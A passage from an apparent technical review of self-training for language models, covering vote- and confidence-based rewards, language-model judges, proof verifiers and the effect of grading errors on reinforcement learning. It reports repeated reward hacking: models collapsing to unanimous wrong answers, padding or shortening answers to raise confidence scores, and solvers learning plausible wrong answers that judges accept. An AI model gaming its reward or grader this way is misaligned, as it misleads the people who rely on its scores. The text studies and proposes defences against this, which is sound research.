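Self-play changes the questions as well as the model, so it is hard to tell what causes a decline. The cause is easier to identify in experiments on fixed sets of human-written questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) was among the first papers to report that training on a majority vote can end in reward hacking and collapse after early gains.

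He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with correct answers and once with the vote. At first, training with the vote worked as well as training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks, and sometimes better. As training with the vote continued, agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell.

They measured the damage with reward accuracy, the share of samples for which the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would. Suppose three of eight samples give the same wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote produces a wrong label but correctly gives those five a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 5/8. If all eight samples later give the winning answer, reward accuracy falls to 0/8.

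In the long runs, reward accuracy fell below 1%, which means the model was giving nearly unanimous wrong answers to almost every question. This is much worse than the ceiling in the constructed example, where 70 of the 100 questions stay right. Strengthening the most common answer to each question separately can't produce this result, so updates on some questions must have changed the answers to others. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that answered 7 to every question would agree with itself perfectly and get the highest possible reward.

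The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable runs lasted only about 1,000 steps.

Rewards for confidence instead of agreement had the same problem. These need only one answer, because they use the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. They fail in ways that follow from their formulas:

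- One reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Models trained on this reward tended towards very short answers.
- Entropy-based rewards average the model's certainty over the length of the answer. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises the average. Models trained on these rewards often padded their answers with repetition.

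To see how training affects individual answers, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct, so the best predictor of success was how well the model's initial confidence matched whether its answers were correct.

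### The case for short runs, small sets and strong models

These rewards may still be useful despite these problems. Most of the benefit comes early in training, when a vote among the model's answers can match the correct answer, so a short run may capture it before the damage starts.

The number of training problems also matters. He et al. trained copies of the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. By the end, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting probabilities as the one trained on 32. The researchers think a small set lets the model memorize particular answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

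This makes the method a natural fit for test-time training. When the researchers tried this with the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, accuracy rose and then stayed level, and scores on a second competition also improved.

In one of their experiments, training on 32 problems with almost all labels wrong still improved scores on a different competition. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, so something else must have helped, perhaps a more consistent way of writing out solutions. The format control in *Self-Questioning Language Models* suggests that such effects can be large. So a rise in test scores is weak evidence that the votes were right.

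Self-play doesn't fit easily into the small-set exception because its main attraction is an unlimited supply of new questions. *R-Zero*, for example, generates 8,000 candidates in every round. Self-play is better suited to short runs. Compared with training on human-labelled problems alone, running *R-Zero* first raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.4 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 3.7. The smaller model did best with two rounds of self-play before the labelled training, and a third removed most of the benefit.

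*R-Zero* also compares its vote-based method with Absolute Zero, a grounded one, by training the same four starting models with each. The vote-based method scored higher in mathematics on all four, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the vote-based method trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on Python. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero was clearly ahead on the smallest model, with 16.0 against 11.1. Still, the lack of grounded checking was evidently not a serious handicap in runs this short.

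The starting model makes a large difference. In mathematics, the two Qwen models gained 7.4 and 5.1 points from R-Zero, while two models derived from Llama gained 2.7 and 2.1. In a later test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the team behind a system called G-Zero, R-Zero lowered the model's average over seven chat, instruction-following and mathematics scores from 42.8 to 40.9.

He et al. use the collapse to test the starting model. They train on the vote and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Seven models lasted between 34 and 383 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, up to 17 points on one competition. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the test used less than a fifth of the tokens of a full training run. Five of the seven models come from the Qwen family, so the test may not work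 as well on other families.

The researchers say that the test needs no correct answers, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definition, since computing reward accuracy requires correct answers. Short runs have the same problem, because the agreement reward can't show when to stop. A few hundred questions with known answers would show when to stop, but the training would then rely on outside information.

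### A signal for tasks without a single answer

Votes are useless for a request such as "write a speech for my sister's wedding", because no two answers will match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the vote with the effect of a hint. The proposer writes a request $q$ together with a short hint $h$. The solver first answers without the hint, producing the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The system then measures how much less probable this same answer becomes when the hint is in the prompt:

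$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the solver's probabilities and $a_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $a_t$. A $\delta$ of 0.05, typical of the training data, means the hint made each token about 5% less probable on average. $\delta$ is close to zero if the solver would have written much the same answer anyway.

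The proposer trains to make $\delta$ large, with penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. The solver then answers each request again, once with the hint and once without, and trains to prefer the answer written with the hint. If this works, the solver will write the better answer without a hint.

The weakness is that $\delta$ measures change, and a hint can change an answer for the worse. Suppose the solver is asked to explain why the sky is blue. A hint to compare light with waves on a pond might lead to a clearer explanation. A hint that the sky reflects the sea would also make the original answer less probable, and the solver would then train to prefer the false explanation. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version of their method, but its error bound grows with the number of pairs in which the hinted answer isn't better, and $\delta$ can't show whether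 there are many such pairs.

The proposer's reward increases with $\delta$, but the solver trains only on the half of the pairs with the smallest $\delta$. The researchers chose this filter because very large shifts can destabilize training and may mean that the hint revealed the answer. The filter made little difference to the average score, which after one round was 35.0 with it and 34.7 without it, compared with 34.0 before training.

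After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from a single test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, and two come from mathematics competitions. Qwen's largest gain was in one of the competitions, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although only about a tenth of the training requests were mathematical. These results suggest that the method does no general harm and may improve reasoning a little.

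They provide much less evidence about open-ended writing, which is what the method was invented for. Only one of the seven scores measures it: the share of answers that a large Qwen model prefers to GPT-4-Turbo's. This rose from 24.1% to 27.9% for Llama and fell from 8.9% to 8.5% for Qwen. The judge played no part in the training, so Llama's gain is unlikely to come from fitting that judge's preferences, but the score still depends on one model's judgment of another model's writing.

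## Answers checked by a language-model judge

A language-model judge can score answers that voting and proof checkers can't, such as essays, plans and informal proofs, though its scores are ungrounded. Voting requires short answers that can match, and a proof checker requires a formal statement. A judge can be useful because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, which Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) call the generator-verifier gap in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*.

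Some answers are easier to check than to find. To find $\int x e^x\,dx$, a student has to think of integrating by parts, but checking the answer $(x-1)e^x$ only takes routine differentiation: $e^x + (x-1)e^x = xe^x$. Checking is no easier for some other questions, such as what a town's population was in 1900. Someone who doesn't know the answer can only judge a proposed figure by whether it sounds right.

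### A model that scores its own answers

An early and influential version of the idea is the system that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers. They added 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

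1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the system averages the scores.
4. The model trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, using direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss has the same form as SPIN's.

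After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of GPT-4 Turbo in 20.4% of comparisons, up from 9.9%. Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from the human-derived scoring examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs. The two rounds then raised agreement to 81.7%.

The average answer also more than doubled in length. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and they supplied both the training reward and the main test scores. The researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model wrote each one, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. They left open whether reward hacking had contributed.

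The model improved little, if at all, at mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The researchers blamed the human-written requests, few of which involved reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to mathematics by having the model compare individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

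### Judging puzzles and integrals

Simonds and colleagues tested self-judging on problems where a program could measure the judge's mistakes. A fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the answers of a solver that started from the same model. The judge saw the question and the final answer, but not the solver's explanation, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

The first experiments used the Countdown puzzle, with four prompts for the judge. With the most explicit prompt, the solver improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as it did when a program judged its answers. With the other three, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers early in training, but the solver then began to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's reward diverged from the true reward, and the solver did poorly on the test puzzles.

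As with a majority vote, the reward alone wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong. The researchers could tell which prompt was safe only because a program checked the same answers.

On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The solver kept improving anyway, although the judge's false-positive rate slowly rose.

The researchers then had Qwen write 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and judge its own solutions. The trained model scored 43% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, which they report as an 8% improvement. Its performance then levelled off, probably because the judge never improved.

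The best evidence for the generator-verifier gap comes from a run with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o scored 42% on the same exam, but a solver trained on GPT-4o's verdicts improved from 50% to 67%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is three or four. The result is still plausible, because the judge can check an answer by differentiating it. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than Qwen and less sensitive to its prompt.

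### An audit with hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when the judge is easier to fool. Zhou kept a set of reference answers hidden from both the solver and the judge, and used it only for measurement. Zhou calls this a hidden anchor.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the solver's reasoning mode and required a short, fixed answer format so that there would be plenty of wrong answers to study.

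On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained bad arithmetic. They were shorter than the wrong answers it had accepted before training, so padding doesn't explain the rise.

In a control with the same data and training method, Zhou rewarded the solver for matching the reference answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. DPO alone therefore didn't cause the inflation. The small gain suggests that this training setup could not improve the solver much, whatever the reward.

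The size of the gap follows from three quantities. Let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction $1-m$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy $a$ gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am$$

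Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, so the gap was $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.507$. The judge was already accepting far too many answers, and training made this worse by raising $f$.

The gap is at most $1-a$, because $m$ can't be negative and $f$ can't exceed 1, since a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. This bound must hold, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments are informative because they show how close training gets to it.

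| Solver and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K variant, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

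TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Its negative gap means the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

With normal reasoning, the gap shrank to about 0.09, largely because the solver made fewer mistakes. The smaller gap makes the main result look rather artificial, since few people would train a model on word problems with its reasoning switched off. But the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the run with normal reasoning.

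Proposers that aim for a 50% success rate also keep self-play away from the safe end of the table, because the gap can reach 0.5 at that accuracy.

The inflation doesn't happen every time. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise.

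### Asking other judges

Perhaps the solver had only learned the quirks of its own judge. To find out, Zhou had other models judge the same answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

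These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Zhou describes this as a blind spot that the judges share. The other judges' false-positive rates rose even though the solver had never trained against those judges, which supports this explanation. But much of the panel's failure comes from how lenient each judge is. If the three judges had made independent mistakes at the rates in the table, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, only moderately below the observed 55%.

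Training against the whole panel didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. If several judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, a solver can get wrong answers accepted by all of them by making those answers more plausible.

### Making the judge answer first

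Zhou also told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou got better results by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, and to accept only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2% on a sample of 128 questions, even though the solver's answer was still visible in the prompt.

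Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which a proposed answer pulls the judge's own calculation towards it. Hiding the solver's answer until the judge had finished its own calculation worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the solver's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

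A judge of this kind inherits its reliability from its ability to solve the problem. If it answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the solver got wrong. With an accuracy of 93%, the limit is 7%. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem exceeded this limit tenfold, so its solutions can't have been independent of the answer it saw. In the rounding example, however, a judge that had learned the school rule would independently write 7 and then accept 7.

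Solving the problem first can make a weak judge less reliable. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose among them. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its own solution before judging, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate widened from 0.59 to 0.64. For Qwen3-8B, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

A judge that must solve each problem first no longer benefits from checking being easier than solving, which was much of the original case for using a judge. Its answer then serves as the answer key, much like the pseudo-label from a vote. GPT-4o gave useful verdicts on integrals even though it scored below the solver, and requiring it to integrate first could have made those verdicts less useful.

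The experiment also gave the judge an unusual advantage. Qwen3-4B answered about 20% of the questions correctly as a solver with its reasoning suppressed, but 93% as a judge working out its own answers. In ordinary self-play, both roles could reason, so they would be more likely to make the same mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from extra working rather than from the order of the steps. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

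The method also needs an answer that a program can compare exactly. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no sentences, so a judge has to assess the argument itself.

### A trained verifier for written proofs

The strongest results for learned judging come from DeepSeek, which trained a model to find errors in proofs written in ordinary language. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to critique each proof and predict its score, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ the expert's.

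A verifier can earn this reward in full with a false criticism. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a special case, a verifier that instead objects to a valid inequality and also gives 0.5 gets full reward. The researchers therefore had experts score the critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could reduce the total reward to zero. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the ratings came from the meta-verifier itself.

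The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. At first, when this model had to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier could easily find errors. The researchers changed the reward to include the quality of the self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the model predicts this score accurately and gives sound reasons. A worthless proof that the model claims is perfect gets a total reward of 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults gets 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets more reward for admitting mistakes than for hiding them, and much more for fixing them.

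As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label these, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

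If each critique has an independent 10% chance of catching an error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 critiques will catch it. But as with the averaging in AlphaZero's search, repetition doesn't help with a mistake that all the critiques share.

For the hardest problems, the finished model generated 64 proofs, critiqued each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

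These grades show that a learned judge can support serious mathematical training. They are stronger evidence than the acceptance rates in Zhou's experiments because people outside the training loop assessed the proofs. But the verifier was first trained on expert scores for proofs and critiques, and people wrote the contest problems.

### How strict should the judge be?

Nvidia's entry in the 2026 Olympiad shows how a similar approach performs on new problems. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model by reinforcement learning, with largely the same rewards as DeepSeekMath-V2 but without the reward for self-assessment. They trained another version to imitate proofs and critiques written by a DeepSeek model. The system used both versions and the original model to write and revise proofs. The official graders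 gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

The two trained versions also checked the proofs. Each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. To test this rule, the researchers had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 300 proofs of practice problems.

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
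|---|---|---|
| original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The strict rule suits a search because accepting a flawed proof ends work on that problem, while a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool for revision and may still become the final submission. In training, rejecting four out of five correct proofs would do much more harm, because those proofs would receive no more reward than flawed ones.

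Even the strict rule accepted a proof that the jury gave no marks. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. The original model also gave this proof full marks all eight times, so adding its judgments wouldn't have helped. Since the jury also consists of language models, the table omits any mistakes that the jury and the panel share.

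The Olympiad provided an independent check on this. The system's own verifiers and the outside jury both estimated its total at about 32 points. The official score was 30, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The overestimate is fairly mild for two very hard problems, though, and the panel hadn't unanimously accepted either proof. The four proofs it did unanimously accept all received full marks.

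### Training a judge on Lean's verdicts

Expert labels are expensive, so Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tried to get labels from Lean instead. A language model writes a proof in which each sentence comes with a matching step in Lean, with no chance to correct its mistakes. Lean then checks the steps in order. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. A second model decides whether the failure comes from a mathematical error or just bad Lean code, and repairs the code if it can. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation. The judge trains only on the ordinary sentences and their labels, so it doesn't need Lean afterwards.

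The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these proofs and, for comparison, on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems. On 200 held-out proofs, the untrained model labelled every step correctly in 48.2%, rising to 60.3% after training on the human labels and 74.7% after training on the Lean labels. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the Lean training data, which favours the Lean-trained judge. That judge also beat the human-label judge on three of four outside benchmarks, but on ProcessBench it scored 74.9 to the other's 83.0. PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers rather than proofs, so some of the Lean-trained judge's advantage may come from training on proofs.

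Training the same model to *solve* mathematics problems barely changed its accuracy as a judge, which was 48.3%. Getting better at solving problems therefore doesn't automatically make a model a better judge, at least when it has to locate an error in someone else's argument.

Lean's verdicts on the formal steps are grounded, but the labels on the English sentences are less certain. A sentence can be right while its Lean version fails, and the second model may mistake this failure for a mathematical error. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review some of the failed steps without seeing their labels. In each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled wrong to be sound. The researchers removed other classes in which most of the flagged steps were sound, but kept these two. The new judge therefore improved despite learning from many doubtful labels.

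## How much error training absorbs from wrong verdicts and bad tasks

The judge that learned from Lean's verdicts improved even though many of the labels it trained on were doubtful. But Zhou's solver needed only two rounds to learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepted. A pattern in the mistakes that the model can learn to exploit matters more than the number of mistakes, which doesn't explain the difference. Self-play adds another kind of error, because a proposer can write tasks that have no right answer. This section starts with fixed sets of valid tasks, where only the verdicts can be wrong.

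### Random errors and the quantity J

Suppose a grader makes random errors, meaning that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. It accepts correct answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FPR. If a share $a$ of the solver's answers are correct, the average reward is

$$\bar r = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting this average from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

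$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1-a)J, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -aJ, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$, and a grader that tosses a coin has $J = 0$. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then $J = 0.7$, and the expected advantages are +0.49 for correct answers and −0.21 for wrong ones. A perfect grader would give +0.7 and −0.3, so the imperfect grader's update is weaker but has the same direction.

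These are averages, and in a single group of eight a wrong answer can easily score higher than a correct one by chance. But random mistakes favour different wrong answers each time, so their effects cancel over many groups while the push towards correct answers remains. If $J$ is negative, the signs reverse and training makes wrong answers more common.

A stricter rule can have a lower $J$. The strictest rule for checking Nvidia's Olympiad proofs accepted 1.1% of wrong proofs but only 18.7% of correct ones, so its $J$ was 0.18. The original model's more lenient rule had a $J$ of 0.46 and would give a stronger training signal if its errors were random.

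Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into an equation for the speed of learning. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, by which standard GRPO divides. With one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Only $J$ can change the sign of the right-hand side. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero no matter how noisy the grader is. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

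Wrong verdicts can still slow learning badly, though. If a grader rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5, and when half the answers are wrong, learning runs at half the speed it would with a perfect grader. When only 10% are wrong, it runs at about a third of that speed, because random mistakes keep $\sigma$ high even though the true rewards hardly vary. Late in training, the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t$ if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, and $1/t^2$ if it never does. Cutting that error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps in the first case and about three times as many in the second.

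### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the unit tests' verdicts. The model's accuracy before training was about 12.8%. The table shows averages over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
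| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was zero and lost nearly all its ability when $J$ was slightly negative. The last result may overstate the effect of a slightly negative $J$. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers, and answers over the length limit automatically scored zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

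Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment supports the prediction about direction but doesn't test whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, which the equation may explain. At the starting accuracy, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44 with a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers, compared with 0.19 with one that rejects 70% of correct answers. Learning therefore starts more than twice as fast with the second grader. When a solver rarely succeeds, accepting wrong answers harms training more than rejecting correct ones.

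The prediction also changes if training penalizes drift from a reference model, as GRPO often does. The model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ puts that point closer to the reference model. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried several patterns of random error on basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for every answer in a group, and redrew the errors each time a problem came up. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel the signal from another 20% on average, which leaves 60% of the original signal.

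When Qwen3-8B was trained without errors, its average score late in training was 0.890. That average stayed within one point when verdicts were reversed in up to 20% of groups, and fell two points at 30%. Its best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Pu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% errors, but Plesner and colleagues now decline to name a general threshold. The test had only 90 problems, and even at 20% the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

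Reversing the rewards for whole groups also does less harm than reversing them for individual answers. With a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the best score by about 1 point, while reversing individual answers lowered it by nearly 4, although that second figure comes from only two runs. One likely reason is that a group of eight correct answers normally produces no update, and it still produces none when all eight rewards are changed to zero. When only one reward is reversed, that answer looks like the group's only failure, and standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about −2.6.

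Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. In one of these, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was 0.4. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the field may have overestimated how well models in general tolerate errors.

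If the error rates are known, training can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the grader's errors with separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection, and uses those rates to adjust the update. When errors are purely random, the adjustment mostly restores the size of the update, because its average direction was already right. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction of this kind failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

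### Errors that the solver can learn to make

An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on some property of the answer other than its correctness. For example, a judge may accept any answer that opens with a confident phrase. When errors are systematic, the average value of $J$ can be badly misleading.

Suppose a solver gives three kinds of answer:

- 30% are correct, and the grader accepts them with probability 0.9.
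- 65% are ordinary errors, and the grader accepts them with probability 0.1.
- 5% contain a special error that the grader always accepts.

Out of 100 answers, 70 are wrong and the grader accepts 11.5 of those on average, so the false-positive rate is 16.4% and $J$ is about 0.74. The average reward is 0.385, which gives the special error a larger advantage (+0.615) than correct answers (+0.515), even though the grader looks good by both measures.

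In the table, each round multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities. This is the idealized update from the section on voting, with $\beta = 1$.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Special error | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 76% | 3% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
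| 10 | 69% | under 1% | 31% | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 45% | under 1% | 55% | 0.96 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 10% | under 1% | 90% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises at first because correct answers and the special error both replace ordinary errors. Once the ordinary errors are almost gone, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are the special error. The grader accepts this error more often than it accepts correct answers, so $J$ becomes negative and accuracy falls. The average reward rises throughout. If the same 16.4% false-positive rate had applied equally to every wrong answer, accuracy would have reached 94% after five rounds and over 99% after ten.

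The rule about the sign of $J$ still holds in this example, since accuracy rises while $J$ is positive and falls while it is negative. But $J$ can change during training, so a value measured beforehand may not stay accurate. Similarly, the $J$ of Zhou's judge was about 0.31 before training and can't have exceeded 0.09 afterwards, because the judge was accepting 90.6% of wrong answers.

In the example, the special error starts at 5% and overtakes correct answers after about 18 rounds. Starting it at 0.5% would only delay this to about 41 rounds. If the error were rare enough, a real solver might never sample it, and then training couldn't reinforce it. If the error started at 5% but the grader accepted every correct answer, correct answers and the error would grow equally fast, and accuracy would level off at about 86%.

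In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic grading errors affect training on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect grader and added one kind of error at a time. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed training, because the model learned to use another format. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

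Wrongly accepting answers did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the model stopped learning before it could do the sums exactly.

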